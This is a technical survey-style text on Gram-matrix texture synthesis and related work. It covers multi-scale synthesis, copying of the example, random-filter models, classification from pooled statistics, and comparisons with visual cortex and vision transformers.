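The 93 participants were mostly volunteer doctoral students and researchers. In each question, they saw an example and the syntheses of two methods, both as whole images and as a detail. At each of these two scales, they chose the synthesis whose visual impression was closer to that of the example. An ideal synthesis would look like another part of the same material, so participants were not to expect a pixel-by-pixel match. The study collected 3,170 answers at each scale.

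| Textures | Best method for the whole image | Best method for the detail |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | Coarse-to-fine, with or without the spectrum | Coarse-to-fine without the spectrum |
| Regular | Coarse-to-fine with the spectrum | Coarse-to-fine without the spectrum |
| Irregular | Coarse-to-fine, with or without the spectrum | Coarse-to-fine without the spectrum |

Across all textures and both scales, the plain coarse-to-fine method ranked first, followed by the version with the spectrum, Snelgrove's pyramid, the Gatys procedure and deep correlations. The plain method took about an hour per texture, Snelgrove's took 40 minutes and the Gatys procedure took 30. Gonthier and colleagues note that they had not optimised the code, and that they used 2,000 steps although 500 already gave excellent results.

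The spectrum constraint improved the arrangement of regular textures but somewhat degraded their detail. Changing the resolution accounts for most of the improvement in irregular textures, but regular ones still benefit from a statistic that compares distant positions.

The participants are not a random sample, and many researchers know what flaws to look for. The ranking is still more informative than the automatic comparison in the same paper, which measured how closely the wavelet statistics of each synthesis matched those of the example. The plain coarse-to-fine method also scored best in that comparison, but two patch-based methods came next, partly because an exact copy of the example would get a perfect score.

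### When the small image becomes a copy

Gonthier and colleagues also put a number on copying. They record the displacement from each pixel to its best match in the example, which is the same for neighbouring pixels in a copied area. If $n$ of the $N$ pairs of neighbours examined share a displacement, the score is

$$DS = 1-\frac{n}{N}.$$

A synthesis made entirely of pasted 100 × 100 pixel blocks would score about 0.01, since the displacement changes only at block edges, while one whose neighbouring pixels match unrelated places would score close to 1.

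The patch-based methods scored much lower than the neural ones. Snelgrove's method very occasionally produced small copied areas, which Gonthier and colleagues attribute to its strong constraints on the pyramid. They call the measure rough because small shifts and noisy pixel values can hide a copy. The measure may also miss a copied layout if the small patches that fill it are new.

When the first image is very small, the main danger is that the result copies the example's layout. On textures of 1,024 pixels, quality improved up to $K = 2$, but the results became very similar to the example at $K = 3$ and were almost copies at $K = 4$.

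The number of statistics helps to explain the change. Each statistic gives an equation that the new image's colour values must satisfy. If there are far fewer equations than colour values, many images satisfy them all. Once independent equations outnumber the colour values, usually only isolated solutions remain. The example is one of these solutions, so the statistics effectively store it, and a search that matches them closely can find little besides the example.

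Many Gram entries are not independent in a small image. If a layer has $N$ channels and only $M$ positions, with $M$ less than $N$, at most

$$NM-\frac{M(M-1)}{2}$$

entries can vary independently. The first term is the number of activations. The second is the number of independent ways to mix the positions orthogonally, which leaves the Gram matrix unchanged.

An image of 64 × 64 pixels has only 16 positions at pool4. Its Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. At most 8,072 of these are independent, which is close to the layer's 8,192 activations. The matrix therefore determines nearly everything about the layer's activations except how the 16 positions mix.

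Adding up the five layers that Gonthier and colleagues use gives the following limits for a texture of 1,024 pixels.

| $K$ | Width of the smallest image | Colour values | Independent Gram entries, at most | Pool4 field in full-size pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 176,640 | 124 |
| 1 | 512 | 786,432 | 176,640 | 248 |
| 2 | 256 | 196,608 | 143,744 | 496 |
| 3 | 128 | 49,152 | 76,064 | 992 |
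| 4 | 64 | 12,288 | 34,856 | 1,984 |

The statistics begin to outnumber the colour values between $K = 2$ and $K = 3$, which is also where the near-copies begin. This agreement is partly coincidence, because the layers repeat some of one another's information and the search does not match every entry exactly. Snelgrove's smallest level also has nearly three times as many Gram entries as colour values, but small patches are not copied wholesale.

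The size of the smallest image probably matters more than the number of steps. For textures of 2,048 pixels, Gonthier and colleagues used $K = 3$, so synthesis again started at 256 pixels. At this resolution the single-scale Gatys procedure failed, but the spectrum constraint could still enforce large-scale regularity. In style transfer, where a photograph supplies the layout, *Scaling Painting Style Transfer* (2022) applied a multi-resolution method to images of up to 8,196 × 8,196 pixels.

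### A Gram matrix of named filters

A model can also cover several scales without a trained network. GramStatTexNet, a 2026 model by DuTell and colleagues, uses wave-like filters at six scales and four orientations in three colour channels. Each filter produces three maps, two for waves a quarter of a cycle apart and one for the overall strength of the response. This gives 216 channels, and another 24 hold fine detail and blurred copies of the image with no particular orientation.

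The Gram matrix of these 240 channels has 28,920 distinct entries. Nine numbers that describe the pixel colours bring the total to 28,929. The scales double from one to the next, so the coarsest filters are 32 times as wide as the finest. The matrix can therefore relate broad shapes to fine edges at the same place.

DuTell and colleagues tested the model on 141 photographs, three from each of 47 texture classes, using nine automatic measures of similarity. The model beat a colour version of the Portilla–Simoncelli model in 30 to 46 classes, depending on the measure. It beat the Gatys procedure in 32 to 46 classes on the six classical measures, but in at most nine classes on the three network-based measures. They have not yet tested the synthesized images on human observers.

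Because every entry belongs to a known pair of filters, they could group the statistics into families and see what happened without each one.

| Statistics matched | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only pairs that differ in phase type and in scale, orientation or colour | 15,336 | Visibly degraded |
| Only families similar to those in the Portilla–Simoncelli model | 1,758 | Coarse identity of the texture |
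| All except the family of 15,336 | 13,593 | Little visible loss |
| All except pairs that include a fine-detail or blurred channel with another kind of channel | 23,682 | Visible disruption |

The largest family is neither sufficient nor necessary, so the other statistics must contain much of the same information. Removing the smaller family in the last row does more harm, perhaps because its entries relate oriented edges to the broad light and dark areas around them.

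In another experiment, DuTell and colleagues trained a single layer to recognise which crops came from the same photograph, and ranked the statistics by their weight in that layer. The top 5,000 gave acceptable syntheses, but the lowest-ranked gave extremely poor ones. Randomly chosen statistics gave better syntheses than the same number of top-ranked ones. Recognising a texture requires only the statistics that set it apart, whereas synthesis also requires the ones it shares with other textures.

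The model keeps 28,929 statistics at every image size, so they outnumber the colour values in images less than about 98 pixels wide. On six textures, similarity to the example, as measured by the classical metric HaarPSI, fell from 0.526 at 64 pixels to 0.270 at 512. DuTell and colleagues attribute the drop to spreading a fixed number of statistics over a larger image. Since HaarPSI compares corresponding positions, the high score at 64 pixels may also reflect partial copying of the example.

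Applying the model separately to each region, as in studies of peripheral vision, makes the description much larger. For an image with 1.2 million colour values, 115 regions require 3.3 million statistics. Keeping only 5,000 per region reduces the total to 575,000, and the images still look good.

The results for regular textures are mixed. When DuTell and colleagues clustered the 47 classes by their average statistics, chequered, striped, polka-dotted and grid textures ended up close together, so the statistics can identify regular textures as a group. But the chequered class's most distinctive feature was its distribution of pixel values, which doesn't depend on where the squares lie. This distribution probably stood out because most pixels were either very dark or very light.

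They also synthesised eleven textures, each from five different noise images. On DISTS, a network-based measure of difference, the polka-dotted and chequered textures had the worst average scores, 0.454 and 0.403, and the polka-dotted score varied most across noise images. On DreamSim, another network-based measure, the polka-dotted texture was among the best of the eleven, but the chequered texture still ranked near the bottom.

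A striped example had the third-best DISTS score, 0.246, so regularity alone does not predict failure. There was only one image of each kind, so the difference could come from the particular photographs. It could also arise because stripes repeat in one direction, whereas a checkerboard's rows and columns must both stay aligned.

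## What the failures show about the network, and what only about the statistic

When a synthesised brick wall has crooked courses, VGG-19 may have discarded the layout, but averaging its activations to compute the Gram matrix may also have removed it afterwards, or the test applied to the averages may have missed it. The crooked courses alone therefore do not show that VGG-19 fails to represent straight ones.

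### Layout in the activations

The network kept at least some of the layout of brick walls. When Berger and Memisevic added shifted products computed from the same trained network's activations, the courses became straighter. Even if the added terms helped mainly by guiding the search, they could do so only with information that the activations contained.

The same reasoning applies to any pair of statistics. Let $F(x)$ be the feature maps of image $x$, $T$ the Gram matrix and $S$ some other statistic. If two images satisfy

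$$T(F(x)) = T(F(x')) \quad\text{but}\quad S(F(x)) \neq S(F(x')),$$

then $F(x)$ and $F(x')$ must differ. The striped layout P and the half-and-half layout Q on the earlier ring are such a pair if $S$ is the shifted Gram matrix at shift 1.

A network does not need to learn anything to keep layout in its feature maps. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so moving an object moves its activations, even if the weights are random. We therefore can't tell from the presence of layout in the feature maps whether later layers use it.

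Some networks can use spatial arrangement more directly than others. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, pool5 of VGG-19 has 7 × 7 positions, and the next layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position. The arrangement of the 49 feature vectors can therefore affect VGG-19's prediction. ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions and passes only the 2,048 means to its classifier. Because this averaging is part of the network, the arrangement of the last feature vectors cannot affect its prediction. Arrangement can still matter in earlier layers, because later filters combine neighbouring positions and some channels respond to the image border.

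A failed synthesis can establish something more specific about the network, provided that the Gram matrices match. Suppose one combines the channels of a layer with any set of weights $v$. The mean square of the combined response is

$$\frac1M\sum_k\left(v^\top f_k\right)^2 = v^\top G\,v .$$

Two images with the same $G$ therefore have the same mean square for every weighted sum of channels. If one image has straight courses and the other crooked ones, no channel or weighted sum is stronger overall for the straight wall. On the ring, $aA+bB$ has a mean square of $(a^2+b^2)/2$ in both P and Q. A layer's maps can thus contain the layout even if the layer has no feature that detects it. Real syntheses match $G$ only approximately, so they support the weaker conclusion that either any such feature changes the loss too little or the search failed to reduce the loss further.

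### Good textures from untrained filters

One might also infer the opposite, that a network whose Gram matrices reproduce a texture well must have learned the structure of textures. Gatys and colleagues had some evidence for this, because their synthesis failed when they gave VGG-19 random weights. They concluded that the learned features were crucial.

Training alone was not enough, however. Gatys and colleagues also tried the Caffe reference network, a close relative of AlexNet trained to recognise objects. Its textures had a faint grid over them and did not fully match the structure of the examples, even with all the constraints. They attribute the grid to the network's larger receptive fields and strides.

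Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, found that training was not necessary either. They used a single convolutional layer with random weights, set negative responses to zero, and matched one Gram matrix, starting from noise. Their main random models differed in the number and width of the filters.

| Random filters | Width in pixels | Distinct Gram entries |
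|---|---|---|
| 363 | 11 | 66,066 |
| 3,267 | 11 | 5,338,278 |
| 1,024, in eight groups of 128 | 3 to 55 | 524,800 |

More filters of the same width generally gave better textures. Filters learned from photographs did no better than random ones. The model with eight filter widths did best, and across 20 textures its results often rivalled VGG-19's and sometimes looked better. It compared especially well on very regular textures such as a brick wall, grids and scales.

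Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also compared the models without synthesising anything, by cutting ten patches from each of ten textures and measuring the distances between the patches' Gram matrices. The random filters separated patches of different textures about as well as VGG-19 did, while distances between raw pixels did not separate them.

A short calculation helps to explain why random filters work. Let $p_k$ be the list of pixel values under a filter at position $k$, and $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$. Without the step that replaces negative responses with zero, the Gram matrix is

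$$G_{ij}=\frac1M\sum_k (w_i^\top p_k)(w_j^\top p_k)=w_i^\top C\,w_j,\qquad C=\frac1M\sum_k p_k p_k^\top .$$

The matrix $C$ contains the average product of every pair of pixel values in a patch. It therefore gives the autocorrelation of the image for every shift that fits inside the filter, along with the products between different colours. An 11 × 11 colour patch has 363 values, and 363 random filters are almost certainly linearly independent, so their Gram matrix determines $C$, as would the Gram matrix of any other 363 linearly independent filters. This may be why it mattered so little whether the filters were learned or random.

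Replacing negative responses with zero also makes the statistic sensitive to phase. That step probably accounts for much of the benefit of using 3,267 filters, because without it the extra filters would add no new information.

The success on brick walls is then less surprising, because filters 55 pixels wide compare pixels up to 54 pixels apart, much as shifted products do. A patch that large has 9,075 colour values, so the 128 filters cannot capture every comparison, but they record many mixtures of these comparisons.

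Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suspect that the earlier attempt with random weights failed because the optimiser stopped too soon, so they multiplied the loss by $10^7$ to prevent this. The explanation is plausible, but their comparison does not test it separately, because they also used one layer of wide filters where the failed network had many layers of narrow ones. They mention that deeper random networks sometimes reproduced the example exactly, so random weights in several layers do not always make synthesis fail.

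Exact reproduction of the example is a problem in itself, and the single-layer textures also varied less than those from VGG-19. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues attribute both the high quality and the lower variety to easier optimisation, which matches the statistics more closely. In a finite image, perhaps only the example matches every statistic exactly. They therefore argue that defining a texture model requires specifying both the statistics and how large a mismatch is allowed.

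Their results also bear on whether the optimiser or the statistic spoils regular textures. For the grid textures, images from the random filters had a lower VGG-19 loss than images made by minimising that loss directly. The direct search had missed better solutions, so the optimiser was at least partly at fault. However, a near-copy of the example would also have a low loss, so this does not prove that the VGG-19 matrices favour a straight grid in a new sample. For a few textures, especially regular ones such as the wall, the random-filter images looked better by more than the loss indicated, which suggests that the statistic is also at fault.

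A good synthesis therefore shows that a set of statistics is adequate for a texture, but not that training supplied them. Measuring what training contributes would require comparing trained and random weights in the same architecture, with the same number of statistics and an equally thorough search.

### Recognising objects from Gram matrices

Objects can be classified very well from the Gram matrix, even though synthesis makes it look like a poor description of them. Gatys and colleagues computed the Gram matrix of every ImageNet training image at several layers of VGG-19 and trained a linear classifier for each layer. Each classifier scores every class by a weighted sum of the matrix entries and chooses the classes with the highest scores. They tested the classifiers on the central 224 × 224 pixels of the validation images.

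Accuracy rose from layer to layer. At pool5, the correct class was among the classifier's five best guesses for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the complete network. Gatys and colleagues had expected something like this, because recognition has to give the same answer wherever an object appears. They reasoned that the object's identity could therefore be read out separately from its position.

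A pool5 receptive field is wider than the image, so a single activation can depend on the relation between an eye and a mouth, and this information survives the averaging. Spatial arrangement may therefore contribute more to recognition than the small gap of 0.9 percentage points.

The matrix also retains more about the activations than its role as an average suggests. Pool5 has 49 positions and 512 channels, or 25,088 activations. By the limit given earlier for small images, up to

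$$512\times49-\frac{49\times48}{2}=23{,}912$$

of the matrix's entries can vary independently. That leaves only 1,176 dimensions undetermined, which correspond to mixing the 49 positions. So the classifier had almost everything in the layer except the arrangement of its feature vectors. It also had about 131 million weights, slightly more than the three layers it replaced.

A classifier can be highly accurate on photographs yet completely insensitive to a rearrangement. If someone synthesised a jumbled dog with the same pool5 matrix as a photograph of a dog, the classifier would have to give both images the same scores. A test on ordinary photographs would not reveal this, because dogs' ears, fur and noses nearly always appear in the usual arrangement. The test shows that the arrangement of pool5 features is largely unnecessary for naming the objects in ImageNet, a result that reflects the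 task as much as the network.

### Recognising regularity without storing the grid

Pooled features can even indicate whether a texture is regular. Liu, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Deep convolutional neural networks for regular texture recognition*, collected 1,230 regular and 1,230 irregular textures and converted them to greyscale. They then fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to tell the two groups apart. The best network, Inception-ResNet-v2, classified 97.78% of test images correctly, averaged over ten splits of the collection.

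Liu and colleagues then replaced the network's final classification stage with Fisher vectors, a statistic that ignores the order of the positions. The last convolutional layer gives an 8 × 8 grid of feature vectors. They described the typical distribution of such vectors with 64 overlapping clusters and recorded how the means and variances of each image's vectors differed from those of the clusters. A separate classifier using these differences reached 97.71%. The same method reached 90.76% with SIFT features, an older description of local edges that uses no neural network.

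Shuffling the 64 positions would leave the Fisher vector unchanged, so it doesn't record their arrangement. It can still reflect regularity if activations respond to repetition within their receptive fields. An average of such activations might show that a wall has repeating bricks without showing where they are. This is enough to classify the wall, but synthesis also has to align the bricks. The further training probably helped classification too, because it favored features that respond to repetition.

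Some of the errors suggest that the network detected regularity locally. It gave a picture of planks only a 0.01 probability of being regular, because the wood grain was noisy and only the gaps between the planks repeated. It also classified some irregular images with many sharp edges as regular. Over the ten tests, it made 71 errors in 2,500 classifications of irregular images and 40 in 2,500 classifications of regular images.

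Liu and colleagues conclude that current convolutional networks do not use long-range structure. They examined only a few misclassified images, which is thin evidence for such a general claim. Inception-ResNet-v2 also averages over positions before its final layer. The error on the planks could therefore have occurred because the earlier layers lacked a suitable feature, or because the network's own averaging removed the regular spacing.

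### Scrambled objects in the brain

If recognition can work without some of the spatial arrangement, the brain areas involved in it might also be insensitive to that arrangement. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, tested this with photographs of objects and synthesised images with similar features in scrambled arrangements. In an odd-one-out task, people readily noticed the scrambling. Jagadeesh and Gardner also measured responses in category-selective cortex, the visual regions that respond more strongly to some categories, such as faces, than to others.

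These responses separated different categories of object but barely distinguished an intact object from its scrambled version. The features of networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to scrambling. Jagadeesh and Gardner conclude that the regions provide a set of complex, texture-like features that other parts of the brain can use for many purposes, rather than a finished description of the object.

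If a scrambled image was synthesized to match the original's pooled features in some network, comparing those features cannot distinguish the two images, whatever the feature maps contain. The comparison is informative about the network only if it includes features or positions that the synthesis did not match.

The cortical measurements are also a kind of pooled statistic, because brain imaging combines the activity of many neurons in each measurement. Two images could produce different patterns across the neurons but nearly the same measured response. Since people can see the difference between the images, their brains must preserve it somewhere, either in a form that the measurements missed or in other regions.

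Jagadeesh's thesis, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), proposes that people might get from such features to objects through attention and task demands, which select and integrate the features. If so, perception would differ from the measured responses partly because of read-out, the step that turns a representation into a judgement.

Recordings from individual neurons support a similar distinction. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* (2024) reports recordings from macaques viewing objects whose shape, surface texture and pose varied independently. The recordings came from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway involved in recognising objects. The researchers could decode both shape and texture from the responses, though texture more accurately. When they used the responses to decide which of two images matched a third,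 the match was consistently the image with the same texture rather than the one with the same shape, as it was for the network models. The matching test alone would have suggested that the responses carried no information about shape, but the decoder recovered it. The researchers suggest that further processing, perhaps in later areas, uses these features to represent shape.

The preference for texture-like images also changes along the pathway. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) describes experiments in which neurons' responses guided two image generators, one that tended to produce textures and another objects. Later visual areas gradually favoured the object generator. The generators also differed in architecture and training, so the experiments cannot show which of their properties the neurons preferred.

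### Human texture classes and brain-likeness

De Paolis and colleagues found no sign that networks that resemble the brain in object recognition have better texture representations. In their clustering test of twelve networks, described earlier, the best Gram matrices supplied about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify a texture's class, which on average leaves uncertainty equivalent to about seven equally likely classes.

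De Paolis and colleagues then compared each network's best result with its Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks of how well a network predicts brain responses and behaviour in object recognition. The correlation was −0.13 with the overall score and ranged from −0.03 to −0.26 with the separate scores for behaviour and brain areas. None of these correlations was statistically significant. They conclude that texture perception involves mechanisms that object-recognition networks do not capture, possibly including the use of context.

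Twelve networks are too few to rule out a relationship. At that sample size, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 in absolute value to be significant, and a value of −0.13 is compatible with anything from about −0.65 to 0.48. Ten of the twelve also belong to three families of closely related designs, so the sample provides less independent evidence than twelve unrelated networks would.

The Gram matrices may also contain some of the missing information, beyond the 2.7 bits that clustering recovered. The clustering algorithm grouped images by the straight-line distance between their matrices, without using the human labels. Entries with large values dominate that distance, whether or not they matter to people. A classifier trained on the labels could give more weight to small but informative entries, as the classifier for ImageNet objects could.

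### Transformers and people

In another 2026 study, de Paolis and colleagues compared VGG-19 with three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT. A transformer divides an image into patches and computes each patch's features using all the other patches, so it can relate distant positions without a long series of filters. The images included the texture photographs and syntheses described earlier, random noise, and photographs of objects.

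To compare two models, they checked whether images that were close together in one were also close together in the other. Let $r^A_{ij}$ be the rank of image $j$ among the neighbours of image $i$ in model $A$, with 1 for the nearest. For $N$ images, the measure is

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j:\;r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}.$$

If the nearest neighbours in $A$ are also the nearest in $B$, the value is close to 0. If the two models order the images independently, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the value is about 1. De Paolis and colleagues averaged the values for the two directions and subtracted the result from 1, so a higher final score means closer agreement.

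The transformers agreed strongly with one another on every kind of image except noise. Their agreement with VGG-19 was weak for the synthetic textures, about 0.5 for texture photographs, and about 0.75 for objects.

Fifty-one participants did an odd-one-out task like that of Wallis and colleagues. They saw the textures for 200 milliseconds and had to find the one from a different source. The transformers' features predicted the participants' performance better than VGG-19's did.

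The result may depend partly on how the researchers summarised the features. They say they averaged the transformers' patch features over each image, but for VGG-19 they mention only using the outputs of selected layers. If those outputs kept their positions, two samples of the same gravel would have very different VGG-19 features because their stones lie in different places. Averaging would remove that difference from the transformers' features. The study also included only one convolutional network, so it cannot show that transformers in general are closer to people. A fairer test would apply the same averaging to every model and include several convolutional networks.

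The transformers' features combine information from distant patches before averaging, so the means can retain some relations between positions. Their success therefore doesn't show that layout is unimportant.

### A network built to compute averages

With most networks, researchers have to work out after training whether the network computes anything like a texture statistic. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, avoid this by setting a network's initial weights so that it computes such a statistic, the scattering transform. They then train the network to classify textures while limiting how far the weights can move.

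The scattering transform filters an image with wavelets, takes the strength of each response, and filters the resulting maps again. At the end it averages over positions. For two wavelets $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$, a coefficient has the form

$$S=\big|\,|x*\psi_1|*\psi_2\,\big|*\phi ,$$

where $*$ denotes filtering and $\phi$ is an averaging window. The second filter measures how the strength of the first response changes across the image, so the coefficient records some arrangement before the averaging.

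A simplified version on the ring shows how this works. It replaces each wavelet with the size of the difference between values at neighbouring positions, and then averages these sizes.

| Layout | After one step | Average | After two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11001100 | 01010101 | 0.5 | 11111111 | 1 |
| 11101000 | 00111001 | 0.5 | 01001011 | 0.5 |

Distinguishing the two rings takes two steps. The final average still does not depend on position, and rotating either ring would not change it.

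In the initial network of Zhang and colleagues, insensitivity to layout on the scale of the averaging window is a known property of the network itself, so researchers need not infer it from failed syntheses. This interpretation becomes less exact as training moves the weights, so Zhang and colleagues keep the trained weights $\Theta$ within a radius $R$ of the initial weights $\Theta_0$. A smaller radius also tightens their bound on the gap between errors on training images and errors on new ones. They prove that, under a stability condition, this bound grows in proportion to $R/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ here is the number of training images.

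The method used by Zhang and colleagues assumes that every image is a sample from a random process, that one sample is large enough to estimate the process's statistics, and that these statistics differ between classes. Images of gravel fit these assumptions well. The researchers also conjecture that networks in general recognise patterns by estimating such statistics. The accuracy of the pool5 classifier is compatible with this conjecture, but we would expect the same accuracy if large receptive fields had already detected the arrangement of an object's parts. Results from a network designed to average cannot show which explanation is right for networks trained in the ordinary way.

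### Finding where the information was lost

Researchers can find where layout is lost by testing the same property, such as whether the courses in a brick wall are straight, at several points between the image and the final judgement.

1. Make many pairs of images with the same bricks and mortar, one with straight courses and one with crooked courses. Keep the brightness and the small-scale detail as similar as possible, and set aside some walls for testing.
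2. Train a classifier on the pixels to tell straight from crooked. If it fails, the images or the classifier are unsuitable, and a failure on the network's features would mean nothing.
3. Train the same type of classifier on the complete feature maps of one layer, with their positions intact. Repeat with random weights to see how much of any success is due to training.
4. Train a classifier on the Gram matrices of the same feature maps, and another on the shifted Gram matrices.
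5. Compare these results with the test that first suggested a failure, such as clustering, distance or synthesis.

The pattern of results then indicates where the information was lost.

| Complete feature maps | Gram matrices with a trained classifier | Original test | Likely place of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| fail | fail | fail | the network |
| succeed | fail | fail | the averaging |
| succeed | succeed | fail | the read-out |

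A failure on the complete feature maps is the hardest result to interpret, because a more flexible classifier or more training images might still succeed. Comparing several classifiers makes the conclusion safer. If classifiers fail on the Gram matrices but succeed on the shifted matrices, that is much stronger evidence that the averaging is responsible, since both come from the same activations. If the original test used synthesis, the optimiser is part of the read-out, so one should also compare final losses from different starting images, as described earlier.

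These tests show only whether a layer contains the property. To test whether the network uses it, one can shuffle the positions of the layer's feature vectors, pass the shuffled maps through the remaining layers, and measure how much the network's outputs change. For pool5 of VGG-19, the drop in accuracy would measure how much the final layers depend on the arrangement, although shuffled maps are unlike any that occurred in training. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the outputs cannot change, because the next step averages over all positions.
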